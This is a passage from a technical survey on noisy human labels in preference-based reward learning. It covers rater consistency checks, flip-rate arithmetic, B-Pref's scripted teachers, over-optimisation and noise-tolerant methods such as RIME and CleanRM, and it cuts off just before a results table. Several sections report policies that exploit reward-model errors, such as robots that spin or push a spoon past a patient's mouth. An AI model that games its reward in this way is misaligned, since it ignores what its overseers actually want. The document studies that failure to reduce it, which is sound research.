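A low ratio means that a person gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, which isn't always good. Suppose one person gives every prompt about self-harm a 90, while another gives 90 to requests for methods and 30 to requests for help. The second person will tend to have a higher ratio and a lower average, and may well be the better judge. Careful distinctions like this could explain some of the link between inconsistency and leniency.

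The result is a good reason to check which labellers a filter removes. It doesn't show that the stricter ratings are right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering on this measure produces a better reward model. They also found that age, politics and other personal characteristics predicted almost none of the variation in how inconsistent labellers were, so a questionnaire is unlikely to identify unreliable labellers in advance.

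### Asking again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests consistency more cleanly. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had actually asked. One answer in each pair used stored information about the participant. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Same response preferred three days later | Rate |
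|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If everyone who changed their answer had switched sides, 68% consistency would correspond to an error rate of 20% on each occasion. But the scale included an "about the same" option, so some people may only have softened their view. The researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, so consistency on ordinary pairs could be lower.

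Strong preferences changed less often than weak ones, but with 75 answers from ten people, the gap of 15 percentage points could still be chance. Because of this gap, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on clear preferences. Recording the strength of each preference takes a teacher almost no effort and predicts which labels may change better than a general question about confidence at the end.

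### Is it just inattention?

A simpler explanation for the conflicting scores is inattention. Someone who drags a slider to a random position can easily rate the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. If so, researchers need clearer tasks and better screening rather than a theory of missing preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that conflicts persist among people who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous items consistently, and that conflicts depend on wording and content, which carelessness alone would not explain.

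The reply works better for PluriHarms than for the 44 repeats. Large conflicts were almost five times as common for the reactor requests as for the Goldman Sachs questions, although largely the same people rated both. But attention can also vary with content, and people are likely to skim an item such as a polite greeting. Passing one attention check is also weak evidence that a rater was still paying attention by the two hundredth answer.

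*FARPLS* suggests that at least some inconsistency is avoidable when people judge robots. Its improved interface raised consistency by ten percentage points, but people spent 39% longer on the task. The study can't separate the effect of the added information from the effects of the reminders or the extra time.

### A minimal measurement plan

Researchers can continue all three checks from the pilot test during ordinary labelling. The example below assumes five teachers who each compare 400 pairs of clips.

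1. **Repeats:** show each teacher 20 earlier pairs again, with left and right swapped. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, at least 20 other items in between and, if possible, a different session.
2. **Shared pairs:** give 100 ordinary pairs to three teachers instead of one. Report raw agreement and kappa, and count ties separately from opposite choices.
3. **Known answers:** mix in the same 30 pairs for everyone, with answers that experts settled as they did for the pilot. Include easy and difficult pairs, and state the reference whenever reporting the error rate.

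This adds 100 repeats, 200 shared labels and 150 known-answer labels to the original 2,000, an increase of 22.5%. At three to five seconds each, the extra labels take the teachers 23 to 38 minutes in total.

Twenty repeats are enough to spot someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful teachers. If a teacher gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) used 20 hidden repeats per person to weight the results of ten people who chose actions for robots. Weights based on so few answers depend heavily on chance, so it is safer to pool the repeats and estimate the whole group's consistency.

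Comparing the checks helps identify the cause of errors. If repeated questions imply an error rate of 10%, but teachers wrongly answer 25% of the questions with known answers, slips alone can't explain the difference. The teachers are probably making the same mistakes each time or following a different standard from the experts. The researcher should watch the disputed clips with the teachers before buying more labels.

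## Estimating what wrong labels do to the reward and the policy

The harm that wrong labels do to an agent depends on which labels are wrong and on how far training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. A researcher who knows only that 20% of the labels are wrong therefore can't work out how much worse the agent will be.

### Random flips keep the order but shrink the gaps

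Uniform noise is the simplest case. Suppose a teacher prefers clip A with probability $p$ but presses the wrong key with probability $e$, whatever the clips show. The software records a win for A if the teacher chose A and pressed the right key, or chose B and pressed the wrong one:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $e = 0.2$, A wins 77% of the recorded comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two returns is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the true gap is 2.94. A reward model that fits the recorded labels perfectly learns a gap of $\ln(0.77/0.23) = 1.21$.

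A flip rate below 50% preserves the order of the clips. If most labels for a pair favor clip A, most still do after the flips, but by a smaller margin. At 50%, the two clips in every pair look equally good, and above 50% the order reverses.

| Flip rate | Recorded wins for A (95% without flips) | Fitted gap (2.94 without flips) | Largest gap the labels can show | Labels needed to settle a close pair |
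|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 1.82 | 2.20 | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 77% | 1.21 | 1.39 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 68% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 59% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 25 times |

Wrong labels can change which policy is best because they don't shrink all reward gaps by the same factor. At a flip rate of 20%, a tiny gap shrinks to 60% of its size, a gap of 2.94 to 41% and a gap of 10 to 14%. Suppose a cautious Hopper always earns 2.94 more than a reference clip, while a bold one earns 7 more half the time and the same as the clip otherwise. The bold one is better on average, at 3.5, but a reward model trained on noisy comparisons with the clip would rank the cautious one higher, at 1.21 to 0.69.

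The shrunken gaps are also inconsistent. If A beats B by 2.94 and B beats C by 2.94, A should beat C by 5.89. With 20% of labels flipped, the implied gaps are 1.21, 1.21 and 1.38, but the first two add up to 2.42. Cao and colleagues make the general point that a teacher who follows the Bradley–Terry model is noisy on close pairs but unbiased, while one who errs on easy and hard pairs alike produces labels that no reward function can explain. Two datasets with the same error rate can therefore cause different amounts of damage.

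The last column of the table follows from how flips weaken the teacher's preference. If the teacher prefers A with a probability slightly above 50%, flips multiply the excess over 50% by $1-2e$, so the number of labels needed to detect it grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2e)^2$. For example, when a teacher prefers A 60% of the time, a majority vote needs about 65 labels to have a 95% chance of picking A. With 30% flips, it needs about 420. A reward model pools information across many pairs, so it doesn't need 420 labels for each pair, but flips make the dataset as a whole less informative in a similar way.

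Some researchers flip labels and others replace them with random ones, so their noise percentages are not comparable. Replacing a share $q$ of labels with coin tosses flips only a share $q/2$ of the labels, because half the tosses give the right label. A dataset with 50% random labels therefore has a flip rate of 25% and needs four times as many labels as a clean one.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a related result for language models that learn directly from comparisons. It treats good and bad examples as two clusters in the network's internal representation. If the clusters are far apart, the model still orders nearly all new pairs correctly at flip rates approaching 50%. The flip rate must stay below 50% by a margin that shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log N / N}$ for $N$ labels, so the margin is almost eight times smaller with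 100,000 labels than with 1,000. When the clusters overlap, the model needs far more data to tolerate the same noise.

### Errors that follow a pattern

More labels help against random flips because the teacher is right more often than wrong on every pair. With structured noise, teachers can be wrong more often than right on some pairs. Suppose two datasets both have an error rate of 20%. In the first, teachers mislabel every pair 20% of the time. In the second, they mislabel a quarter of the pairs 80% of the time and never mislabel the rest. Taking the majority of nine independent labels for each pair reduces the error rate to 2% in the first dataset but raises it to 24.5% in the second, because the majority is wrong on nearly all of the pairs that teachers usually mislabel.

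*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the teacher overlooks a small but important difference between two clips, a barely visible ball. Other people watching the same clips would probably overlook it too, so their wrong labels would agree and a noise filter would have difficulty detecting them.

Structured noise distorts the reward even when teachers are right most of the time on every pair. Suppose a faster flip and a neater landing are each worth 1 point, but teachers misjudge speed 5% of the time and neatness 35% of the time. The fitted values are then 0.89 for speed and 0.28 for neatness. The agent will sacrifice neatness for speed because neatness is harder to judge, even though the teachers care about both equally.

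### A wrong model of the teacher

The Bradley–Terry formula is an assumption about how people answer, and accidentally pressing the wrong key is only one way people violate it. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how accurate such an assumption has to be when rewards are inferred from demonstrations, so their theorems apply to comparisons only by analogy.

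Their first result is that, for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of exactly those actions that appear in the data. Real people are unlikely to have biases that affect exactly those actions.

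The second result puts a limit on the error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the parameters of the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones. $D$ is the average KL divergence between the person's actual action probabilities and those the model assumes, which measures how much the two differ. The constant $c$ reflects how sharply the probability of an action depends on the reward. Halving $D$ halves the limit, so a more accurate model of people gives a tighter guarantee on the inferred reward. In grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including tests with human data, small modelling errors led to small reward errors.

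The limit holds only if these probabilities respond smoothly to the reward (strong log-concavity). For example, making chocolate more rewarding should never make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. A teacher who makes mistakes at a fixed rate does not satisfy strong log-concavity, because the chance of a wrong answer stops falling once it reaches $e$, however large the gap in reward becomes. Hong and colleagues also limit only the error in the reward, and they point out that in some environments a small reward error can have a large effect on the policy.

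*Human irrationality* (2021) compared rewards inferred with the correct model of a biased person and with a standard model that assumes noisy but unbiased choices. Using the standard model did much more harm than the bias itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far ahead to notice. Under the standard model, this choice implies that the nearby reward is almost as good or better. With the correct model, the bias sometimes made the reward easier to infer.

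*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines wrong assumptions about the options a person could choose from. If a robot wrongly assumes that a shopper had a chance to evaluate a cheaper product, it may infer that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot's estimate moves towards the opposite of the true reward. Comparisons reduce this risk because the software has a record of which two clips it showed, though not of what the teacher noticed in them.

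### B-Pref's scripted teachers

Besides the teacher who slips, B-Pref includes several others with different faults. Lee and colleagues have all of them choose between two segments of $H$ steps using a modified Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\left(r_t^A - r_t^B\right)\right)}$$

The rewards $r_t$ come from the task's own reward function. A large $\beta$ makes the choice reliable, and a $\gamma$ below 1 gives more weight to the end of the clip. The teacher then reverses the answer with probability $\epsilon$. The benchmark starts from a perfect teacher and changes one thing at a time:

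| Teacher | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$ | Always picks the higher return |
| Random choice | $\beta = 1$ | Errs mostly on close pairs |
| Short memory | $\gamma = 0.9$ | In a 50-step clip, the last 10 steps carry 65% of the weight |
| Slips | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Reverses 10% of answers, easy or hard |
| Skips | Threshold of 10% | Gives no answer when both returns are low |
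| Ties | Threshold of 10% | Calls a tie when the returns are close |

Each threshold is a tenth of the agent's current average reward over a segment of that length. If that average is 25 points, the teacher skips pairs in which both segments earn less than 2.5, or calls a tie when their rewards differ by less than 2.5. The thresholds rise as the agent improves.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tying teachers, who never give a wrong answer. Random choice and slips both often led to poor performance.

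Slips do more damage than the flip formula suggests. At a flip rate of 10%, labels should lose about a third of their value, and the robot-arm agents had budgets of 10,000 or 20,000 labels. But the formula only holds if the reward model averages out the errors. A neural network can fit individual wrong labels, and the policy can then exploit the resulting mistakes in the reward. Softening the labels, so that the reward model is never trained towards complete certainty, helped only marginally in a test on the Walker with 500 labels.

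On the four-legged Quadruped, agents learned better from teachers who called ties or skipped pairs than from the perfect teacher. Lee and colleagues don't establish why, but one possible reason is that the perfect teacher picks a winner as firmly when the returns are 10.01 and 10.00 as when they are 10 and 1. The label for the close pair is correct, but it pushes the reward model to exaggerate a trivial difference. Calling a tie prevents that, and skipping a pair in which both attempts fail keeps the model from learning fine distinctions between failures.

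B-Pref's scripted teachers are a mild test because real people combine several faults, and because only the teacher with a short memory systematically misjudges some kinds of behaviour more than others. An algorithm that learns well from all six could still fail with teachers who share a misconception.

### The policy seeks out the errors

A reward model that is accurate on average can still mislead a policy, because training steers the policy towards the behaviours the model rates highest, which are often overrated. Suppose 1,000 behaviours are equally good and the model's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The behaviour with the highest estimate is overrated by about 3.2 on average, compared with 1.5 if there are only ten behaviours. An agent that searches more widely therefore tends to find larger errors, and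 wrong labels add to the errors in the reward model.

If teaching continues, the next questions show the agent's new behaviour. This helps to repair the reward if the earlier errors were random slips, because the teacher sees the overrated behaviour and usually judges it correctly, and the reward model then lowers its estimate. But the teacher has to compare the behaviour with something better. If both clips show the same bad habit, the answer only ranks two versions of it. B-Pref draws its pairs from all of the agent's stored experience, so old and new behaviour can appear side by side. If the teacher shares the reward model's mistake, as with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, each new round of questions makes the mistake worse.

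In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 error-free comparisons collected in advance, then trained policies on those rewards without later corrections.

| Simulated task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
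| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Most of the feeding clips showed a spoon approaching from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction, so the robot carried it past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The reaching robot learned to spin. In both cases, the learned reward was higher for the failed policy than for the successful one, so the reinforcement-learning algorithm had worked correctly.

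Tien and colleagues then added errors modelled on B-Pref, including 10% label flips. The policies became much worse, but the reward models' accuracy on new pairs stayed high. With random choice or skipping, accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect teacher. On behaviour like that in the training clips, the rewards learned from faulty teachers were closer to the true reward than those learned from a perfect teacher, but they were further from it on the behaviour that the trained policies produced.

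The harm from skipping appears to contradict the Quadruped result. The timing of the labels probably explains the difference. A teacher who skips pairs of bad clips leaves the reward model with little information about bad behaviour. In B-Pref the teacher can still see the agent's later mistakes, whereas Tien and colleagues' agents had no teacher left to correct them.

### Over-optimisation with noisy labels

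Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the predicted reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known early measurements in 2023, using language models. They used a large reward model instead of people to label the training data for smaller reward models. During policy training, the large model's score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then declined. The amount of data also affected the results, but they found no clear rule for how.

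Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found one. For $M$ comparisons and a permitted divergence $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Moving further from the starting policy helps only until $K$ reaches about $\log M$. Beyond that point, the labels contain too little information to guide further changes, and the risk of over-optimisation grows. More labels increase the possible gain slowly: in the simplest reading of the formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases it by only about 40%.

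Aouad and colleagues checked the rule by using small reward models to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers, then scoring the picks with a large model. They repeated the test with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, 33.6% of which contradicted the large model's scores. The rule still fitted well, explaining about 95% of the variation instead of 99%.

This is encouraging, but the errors were concentrated on close pairs, as the reward model assumes. The researchers also used the large model's scores to find the best stopping point, and a real project wouldn't have those scores. As a rough extrapolation, flipping 30% of 300,000 labels would make them about as useful as 48,000 labels without flips. That would lower the ceiling by only 8%, while stopping training at the wrong point can lose far more.

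Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained one language model policy on a reward learned from the original labels and another on a reward learned after flipping 30% of them. A separate reward model scored both policies during training. The first policy kept improving, while the second declined late in training and drifted further from its starting point. Their final win rates were 74.3% and 48.7%.

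Lower error rates also do harm. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), 15% label noise lowered the true score of every algorithm tested, including one designed to prevent over-optimisation, though that one still did best. In a separate part of the study, judged by people, a standard algorithm had improved after 79 training steps but was much worse after 158, while its predicted reward rose throughout.

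These experiments start with a competent language model that needs only moderate changes. A robot that starts with uncoordinated movements has to change its policy much more, so a tight limit on divergence would stop it from learning. Tien and colleagues instead penalised their robots for straying from the behaviour in the labelled clips. Performance got even worse, because the agents learned to exploit the network that calculated the penalty.

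### Why a good benchmark score can be misleading

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward model that learns from seven grades, from "much worse" to "much better", by replacing a growing share of its labels with random grades. The paper measured how often the model picked the better answer on two benchmarks, but did not train a policy.

| Random labels | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
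|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Accuracy fell slowly until every label was random. Moving every label up or down by one grade barely changed the scores, which were 84.6% and 64.7%. Small differences between these results mean little, because moving only 75% of the labels gave a lower RewardBench score than moving all of them.

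The slow decline is not very surprising, because these benchmarks measure only the order of answers, and the order of most answers should survive the noise. A random grade points the wrong way three times in seven and is neutral once in seven, so replacing half of all labels with random grades reverses only about 21% of those with a clear direction and turns another 7% into ties.

A policy is also affected by the size of the gaps between rewards. It can exploit one large overestimate thousands of times, while a benchmark counts it as a single error. In tests by Afsharrad and colleagues without added noise, a standard Bradley–Terry model made 433 errors on RewardBench, favouring the worse answer by 3.8 points on average and by up to 20. Their graded model made 282 errors, averaging 0.5 points. Part of that difference may come from scale, because their method limits the size of its thresholds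 and, with them, the rewards, but training would still push a policy to exploit errors of 20 points.

Zhang and colleagues' study allows a more direct comparison of the effects on the reward model and the policy. Flipping 40% of the labels in the HH-RLHF dataset lowered a standard reward model's RewardBench accuracy only from 66.5% to 64.4%, but flipping 30% cut the trained policy's win rate by more than 25 points. RewardBench contains a fixed set of answers, whereas a policy in training produces new ones, increasingly of the kind that its reward model overrates.

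### Testing with deliberate flips

Researchers can estimate how sensitive their own setup is to wrong labels by flipping some on purpose. If the labels already have an unknown error rate $e$, flipping a random 10% of them changes the rate to $0.1 + 0.8e$. Whatever $e$ is, the labels then carry $0.8^2$, or 64%, as much information about close pairs as before. This suggests comparing agents trained on all the labels with 10% flipped against agents trained on a random 64% of the labels with none flipped, but none of these studies did so.

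If both groups do about as well as agents trained on the full, unaltered labels, random slips probably aren't limiting the project. If both do worse by a similar amount, the project needs more labels. If the flipped labels are clearly more harmful than the missing ones, the training method is handling errors badly, and one that tolerates them better may help more than additional data. The test needs several runs per group, and someone has to watch the resulting policies instead of relying on the reward model's accuracy. It can't detect mistakes that the teachers share, because random flips don't reproduce them.

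## Training a reward model that tolerates wrong labels

Any training method that tolerates wrong labels has to assume something about the errors, because the labels alone don't show which are wrong. The simplest methods assume the same error rate for every comparison. Filters assume that wrong labels contradict the reward model's predictions. Other methods need a small set of expert-confirmed labels or some knowledge of where teachers make mistakes.

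### A fixed chance of a random answer

The 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues built into their loss amounts to a flip rate of 5%, since half of those answers would be right anyway. If $P$ is the Bradley–Terry probability of the answer that the teacher gave, the loss uses

$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05$$

This is what limits the loss from one contradictory label to $-\ln 0.05$, or 3.0.

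Label smoothing changes the label instead of the prediction. With the same 10%, a label of 1 becomes 0.95 and a label of 0 becomes 0.05. A contradictory label still produces almost as large a gradient as it would without smoothing. The table shows the loss from one contradictory label, with the size of its gradient in brackets.

| Predicted gap in favour of the other clip | Plain loss | Random-answer floor | Label smoothing |
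|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.13 (0.88) | 1.85 (0.60) | 2.03 (0.83) |
| 5 | 5.01 (0.99) | 2.88 (0.11) | 4.76 (0.94) |
| 10 | 10.00 (1.00) | 3.00 (0.001) | 9.50 (0.95) |

The methods also differ when there are plenty of labels. Suppose a teacher prefers clip A 95% of the time but presses the wrong key on 5% of answers, so that A wins 90.5% of the recorded comparisons. The plain loss gives a reward gap of 2.25 instead of the true 2.94. The floor recovers 2.94 because it accounts for the flips. Smoothing shrinks the gap further, to 1.85.

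However, the floor weakens every label that contradicts a confident prediction, including correct labels. If the reward model wrongly favours a clip by 5 points, a teacher's correction has a gradient of only 0.11. The floor therefore suits occasional labelling mistakes, but it can slow the correction of a reward model's errors.

### How RIME filters labels

Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes. A label that surprises a partly trained reward model is therefore more likely to be wrong than one that doesn't. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, used this to build a filter on top of PEBBLE. It works as follows:

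1. **Warm start.** While the agent explores, before any labels arrive, the reward model learns to predict the exploration reward. The filter then doesn't have to begin with a random network.
2. **Divergence.** For each label, the software calculates the KL divergence between the label and the prediction. When the teacher has picked a clip, this is simply $-\ln P$, the same as the plain loss.
3. **Threshold for trust.** The software keeps the labels whose divergence is below
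$$\tau = -\ln\rho + 0.5\,\rho + \beta s$$
4. **Threshold for flipping.** It reverses labels with a divergence above $3\ln 10$, or 6.9, which means that the model gave the teacher's answer a chance of less than one in a thousand.
5. **Update.** The reward model trains on the kept and reversed labels. The software sorts all the labels again before the next update, so a label that it leaves out now can return later.

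In the threshold for trust, $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels used in the model's previous update. If every correct label has a loss of at most 0.2, the model gives each correct answer a probability of at least 0.82 and each wrong one at most 0.18, so a wrong label must have a loss of at least 1.7. The first two terms of the formula approximate this lower limit. The last term raises the threshold, because an agent that starts to behave differently produces unfamiliar clips, and correct labels on those can also have a high loss. In this term, $s$ is the standard deviation of the divergences and $\beta$ falls from 3 to 1 during training.

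With 30% of labels flipped, the threshold settled at 0.97 on the Walker and 0.71 on a button-pressing task, which correspond to probabilities of 0.38 and 0.49. So late in training, RIME keeps a label only if the reward model already agrees with it or is nearly undecided.

### RIME's results with random flips and with people

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with several other ways of handling errors, using a scripted teacher that flipped 30% of its answers. The table gives averages over ten runs.

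| Method | Walker, return | Quadruped, return | Button press, success | Hammer, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| PEBBLE, dropping up to 30% of labels with the largest loss | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

Both filters improved performance, while label smoothing barely helped. The simple filter had an advantage because its 30% limit happened to match the true error rate, and RIME had one because only it used a warm start. Without the warm start, RIME scored 457 on the Walker and 64.7% on the button task, which is worse than the simple filter. With the warm start but no filter, it scored only 483 and 25.8%, so most of RIME's benefit came from combining the two.

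The gains were uneven. On the Cheetah, RIME and PEBBLE had almost the same average return (602 and 605) across five error rates up to 30%. The Hammer result varied greatly between runs and required 80,000 comparisons, which would take a person 67 to 111 hours at the usual three to five seconds each.

More labels helped RIME little at very high error rates. With 40% of labels flipped, raising the number of labels from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the Walker's return only from 498 to 555. After adjusting for the flips, those 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 400 correct ones. Yet 500 labels with 10% flipped, equivalent to about 320 correct ones, gave a return of 909. The 10,000 labels therefore probably contained enough information for a higher return, but the training method failed to extract it.

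Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to teach the Hopper a backflip, with 100 comparisons per agent. The students knew only the goal, and did not know which agent they were teaching because the software mixed the clips from RIME and PEBBLE. Almost 40% of the students' labels contradicted the hand-written backflip reward from 2017, but RIME still learned to do several flips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

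This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that RIME can cope with 40% random errors. If the students had erred at random, their 100 labels would have been worth about four correct ones, hardly enough to teach a backflip. Their errors probably fell mostly on close pairs. Some may not have been errors, since the hand-written reward had produced worse-looking flips than human comparisons did.

### Networks that choose labels for one another

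A network that trains only on the labels it fits most easily can reinforce its own errors. Co-teaching tries to avoid this by training two networks that start out differently. Each network selects the labels on which its loss is smallest, and the other trains on them. If one network has memorised a wrong label, the other may still have a high loss on it.

TREND, a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues, applies the idea to three reward models. According to *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, it tolerated random flips in up to 40% of labels but needed demonstrations of the task. It is therefore a poor fit for behaviour that nobody can demonstrate, such as backflips. Using three networks also doesn't protect against an error that all of them learn from the same labels.

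### Filtering live feedback

*CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) adds a filter to Deep COACH, which learns from praise and criticism while the agent acts. A separate network, the classifier, predicts whether an action deserves praise in a given situation. It first learns from a small set of correct signals. In the pole-balancing task, 25 to 40 were enough, depending on the error rate and the version of the method.

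The software then draws a batch of stored signals. If the error rate is 30%, it keeps the 70% that best match the classifier's predictions, reverses some of those that match worst, and trains both the policy and the classifier on the result. The classifier needs continued training because the agent keeps reaching new situations. In one pole-balancing test with 30% errors, continued training raised the share of correct signals among those kept to about 95%, whereas a fixed classifier became less accurate over time.

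With 30% of signals wrong, CANDERE-COACH outperformed Deep COACH in all three test tasks. With 40% wrong, it still did best, but it was unstable when balancing a pole and no longer landed a simulated spacecraft to the required standard. When feedback was unlimited, Deep COACH learned to balance the pole without a filter even with 40% of signals wrong, so filtering matters most when feedback is scarce.

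Li and colleagues used only a scripted teacher, and their method requires a known error rate. Like TAMER, it also assumes that an action in a given situation always deserves the same signal, which the virtual-dog experiment contradicted. A classifier that has learned to predict praise for an action would treat later criticism of it as an error, even if the teacher had deliberately raised the standard.

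### Checking labels against a trusted set

A small set of expert labels provides a standard that doesn't come from the labels under suspicion. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used such a set to look for biased labels in comparisons of chatbot answers. An influence function estimates how the reward model's loss on the trusted set would change if one training label counted slightly more:

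$$I_i = -\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of label $i$'s loss with respect to the network's weights, $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means the label makes the reward model worse on the trusted set.

To test the method, the researchers reversed about 6.6% of 15,000 labels so that they favoured longer answers. Given one reversed and one unaltered label, the method ranked the reversed one as more harmful 80% of the time. For labels that favoured flattery, it did so 71% of the time, while other statistical detectors managed about 60%. Fifty trusted comparisons were enough to find biased labels, but they had to resemble the training data. Using trusted comparisons from a different dataset lowered the success rate to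 62%.

The researchers then had people check the 100 most suspicious labels in the unaltered data. The checkers judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 to be ties. In a random sample of 100, only 13 were wrong. The method is therefore useful for deciding which labels to check first, but acting on its output automatically would be risky, because reversing all 100 labels would have corrected 47 and made 38 correct ones wrong.

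### Giving each item its own error rate

A method can estimate how likely each label is to be wrong and adjust the loss to match, instead of deciding which labels are wrong. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for single ratings of chatbot answers as good or bad. For each answer $x$, a network estimates $\mu(x)$, the chance that people rate it bad if it is good, and $\nu(x)$, the chance that they rate it good if it is bad. The network trains on a trusted 5% of the data, adjusting its estimates to make the corrected ratings match trusted ratings of similar answers as closely as possible.

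If $\ell_1$ is the ordinary loss for the label "good" and $\ell_0$ the loss for "bad", the corrected loss for an answer that people recorded as good is

$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

and the formula for "bad" swaps the roles of the two labels. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.1 and $\nu$ is 0.3. A recorded "good" then costs $1.17\,\ell_1 - 0.17\,\ell_0$, and a recorded "bad" costs $1.5\,\ell_0 - 0.5\,\ell_1$. People record a truly good answer as good 90% of the time and as bad 10% of the time. The average loss is then exactly $\ell_1$, as if nobody had made a mistake.

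That holds only if the estimated rates are right. As $\mu + \nu$ approaches 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so small errors in the estimates have large effects.

In tests with simulated errors on three datasets, CleanRM predicted the correct ratings with lower squared error than 20 other methods. Estimating a separate rate for each answer contributed the most. On the HelpSteer dataset, the reward model explained 34% of the variation in correct ratings, compared with 10% when one rate applied to every answer. Without any correction, its predictions were worse than guessing the average. The trained policies also improved. On HarmBench, a safety test, one language model's score rose from 0.67 with the uncorrected reward model to 0.79 with CleanRM. But the researchers sampled the trusted ratings from the same original ratings they used for testing, so the trusted ratings were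 correct by construction. Real experts would make mistakes. The method also doesn't yet cover comparisons.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, do work with comparisons and use no trusted set. Their formula is the random-answer floor with a separate flip rate $\varepsilon$ for each pair:

$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon\,(1-P)$$

A small model predicts $\varepsilon$, the probability that a label is wrong, from features such as the lengths of the two answers and the gap between their predicted rewards. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the label has no effect, and above 0.5 it counts as evidence for the answer the labeler rejected. Training alternates between this model and the language model.

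In one experiment, simulated errors affected 40% of the labels and depended on features of the answers. A language model with eight billion parameters trained with the method won 68.5% of contests against its starting version, compared with 56.1% for both standard training and label smoothing. However, the simulated errors suited the method because they came from the same kind of formula it uses. On one of the original datasets, with no added errors, a smaller language model did no better with the method than with standard training (66.9% against 67.0%).

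A deeper problem with leaving out the trusted set is that researchers can't tell from the labels alone whether teachers are making mistakes. Teachers who often favour the longer of two answers when the lengths differ greatly may be wrong, or they may really want more detail. More generally, Pan and colleagues note that error rates for individual items usually can't be worked out from noisy labels alone. A researcher who skips the trusted set has to supply the missing knowledge by choosing the features.

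### Testing filters on structured errors

Most tests of these robot-training methods used random flips, which are the easiest errors to filter. The main test with structured errors comes from *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, published in January 2026. Its scripted teachers gave wrong answers on 10% to 40% of pairs, and the researchers chose these pairs in several ways:

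- **Similar clips:** the teacher errs more often when two clips are alike. One version compares the raw numbers that describe the clips, while another first has a separate network compress each clip into a shorter description.
- **Different torques:** the teacher errs on pairs that differ greatly in how hard the robot's motors work, because violent movements can look unstable.
- **Close predictions:** the software ranks pairs by how close their predicted returns are and reverses the labels of the closest ones. The errors move as the reward model changes.
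- **Combinations:** a weighted average of the closeness of the predictions and one of the other measures decides which labels are wrong.

The table shows average returns over five runs with 30% of labels wrong. Each cell lists the return for RIME first, then the return for PEBBLE, which has no filter.

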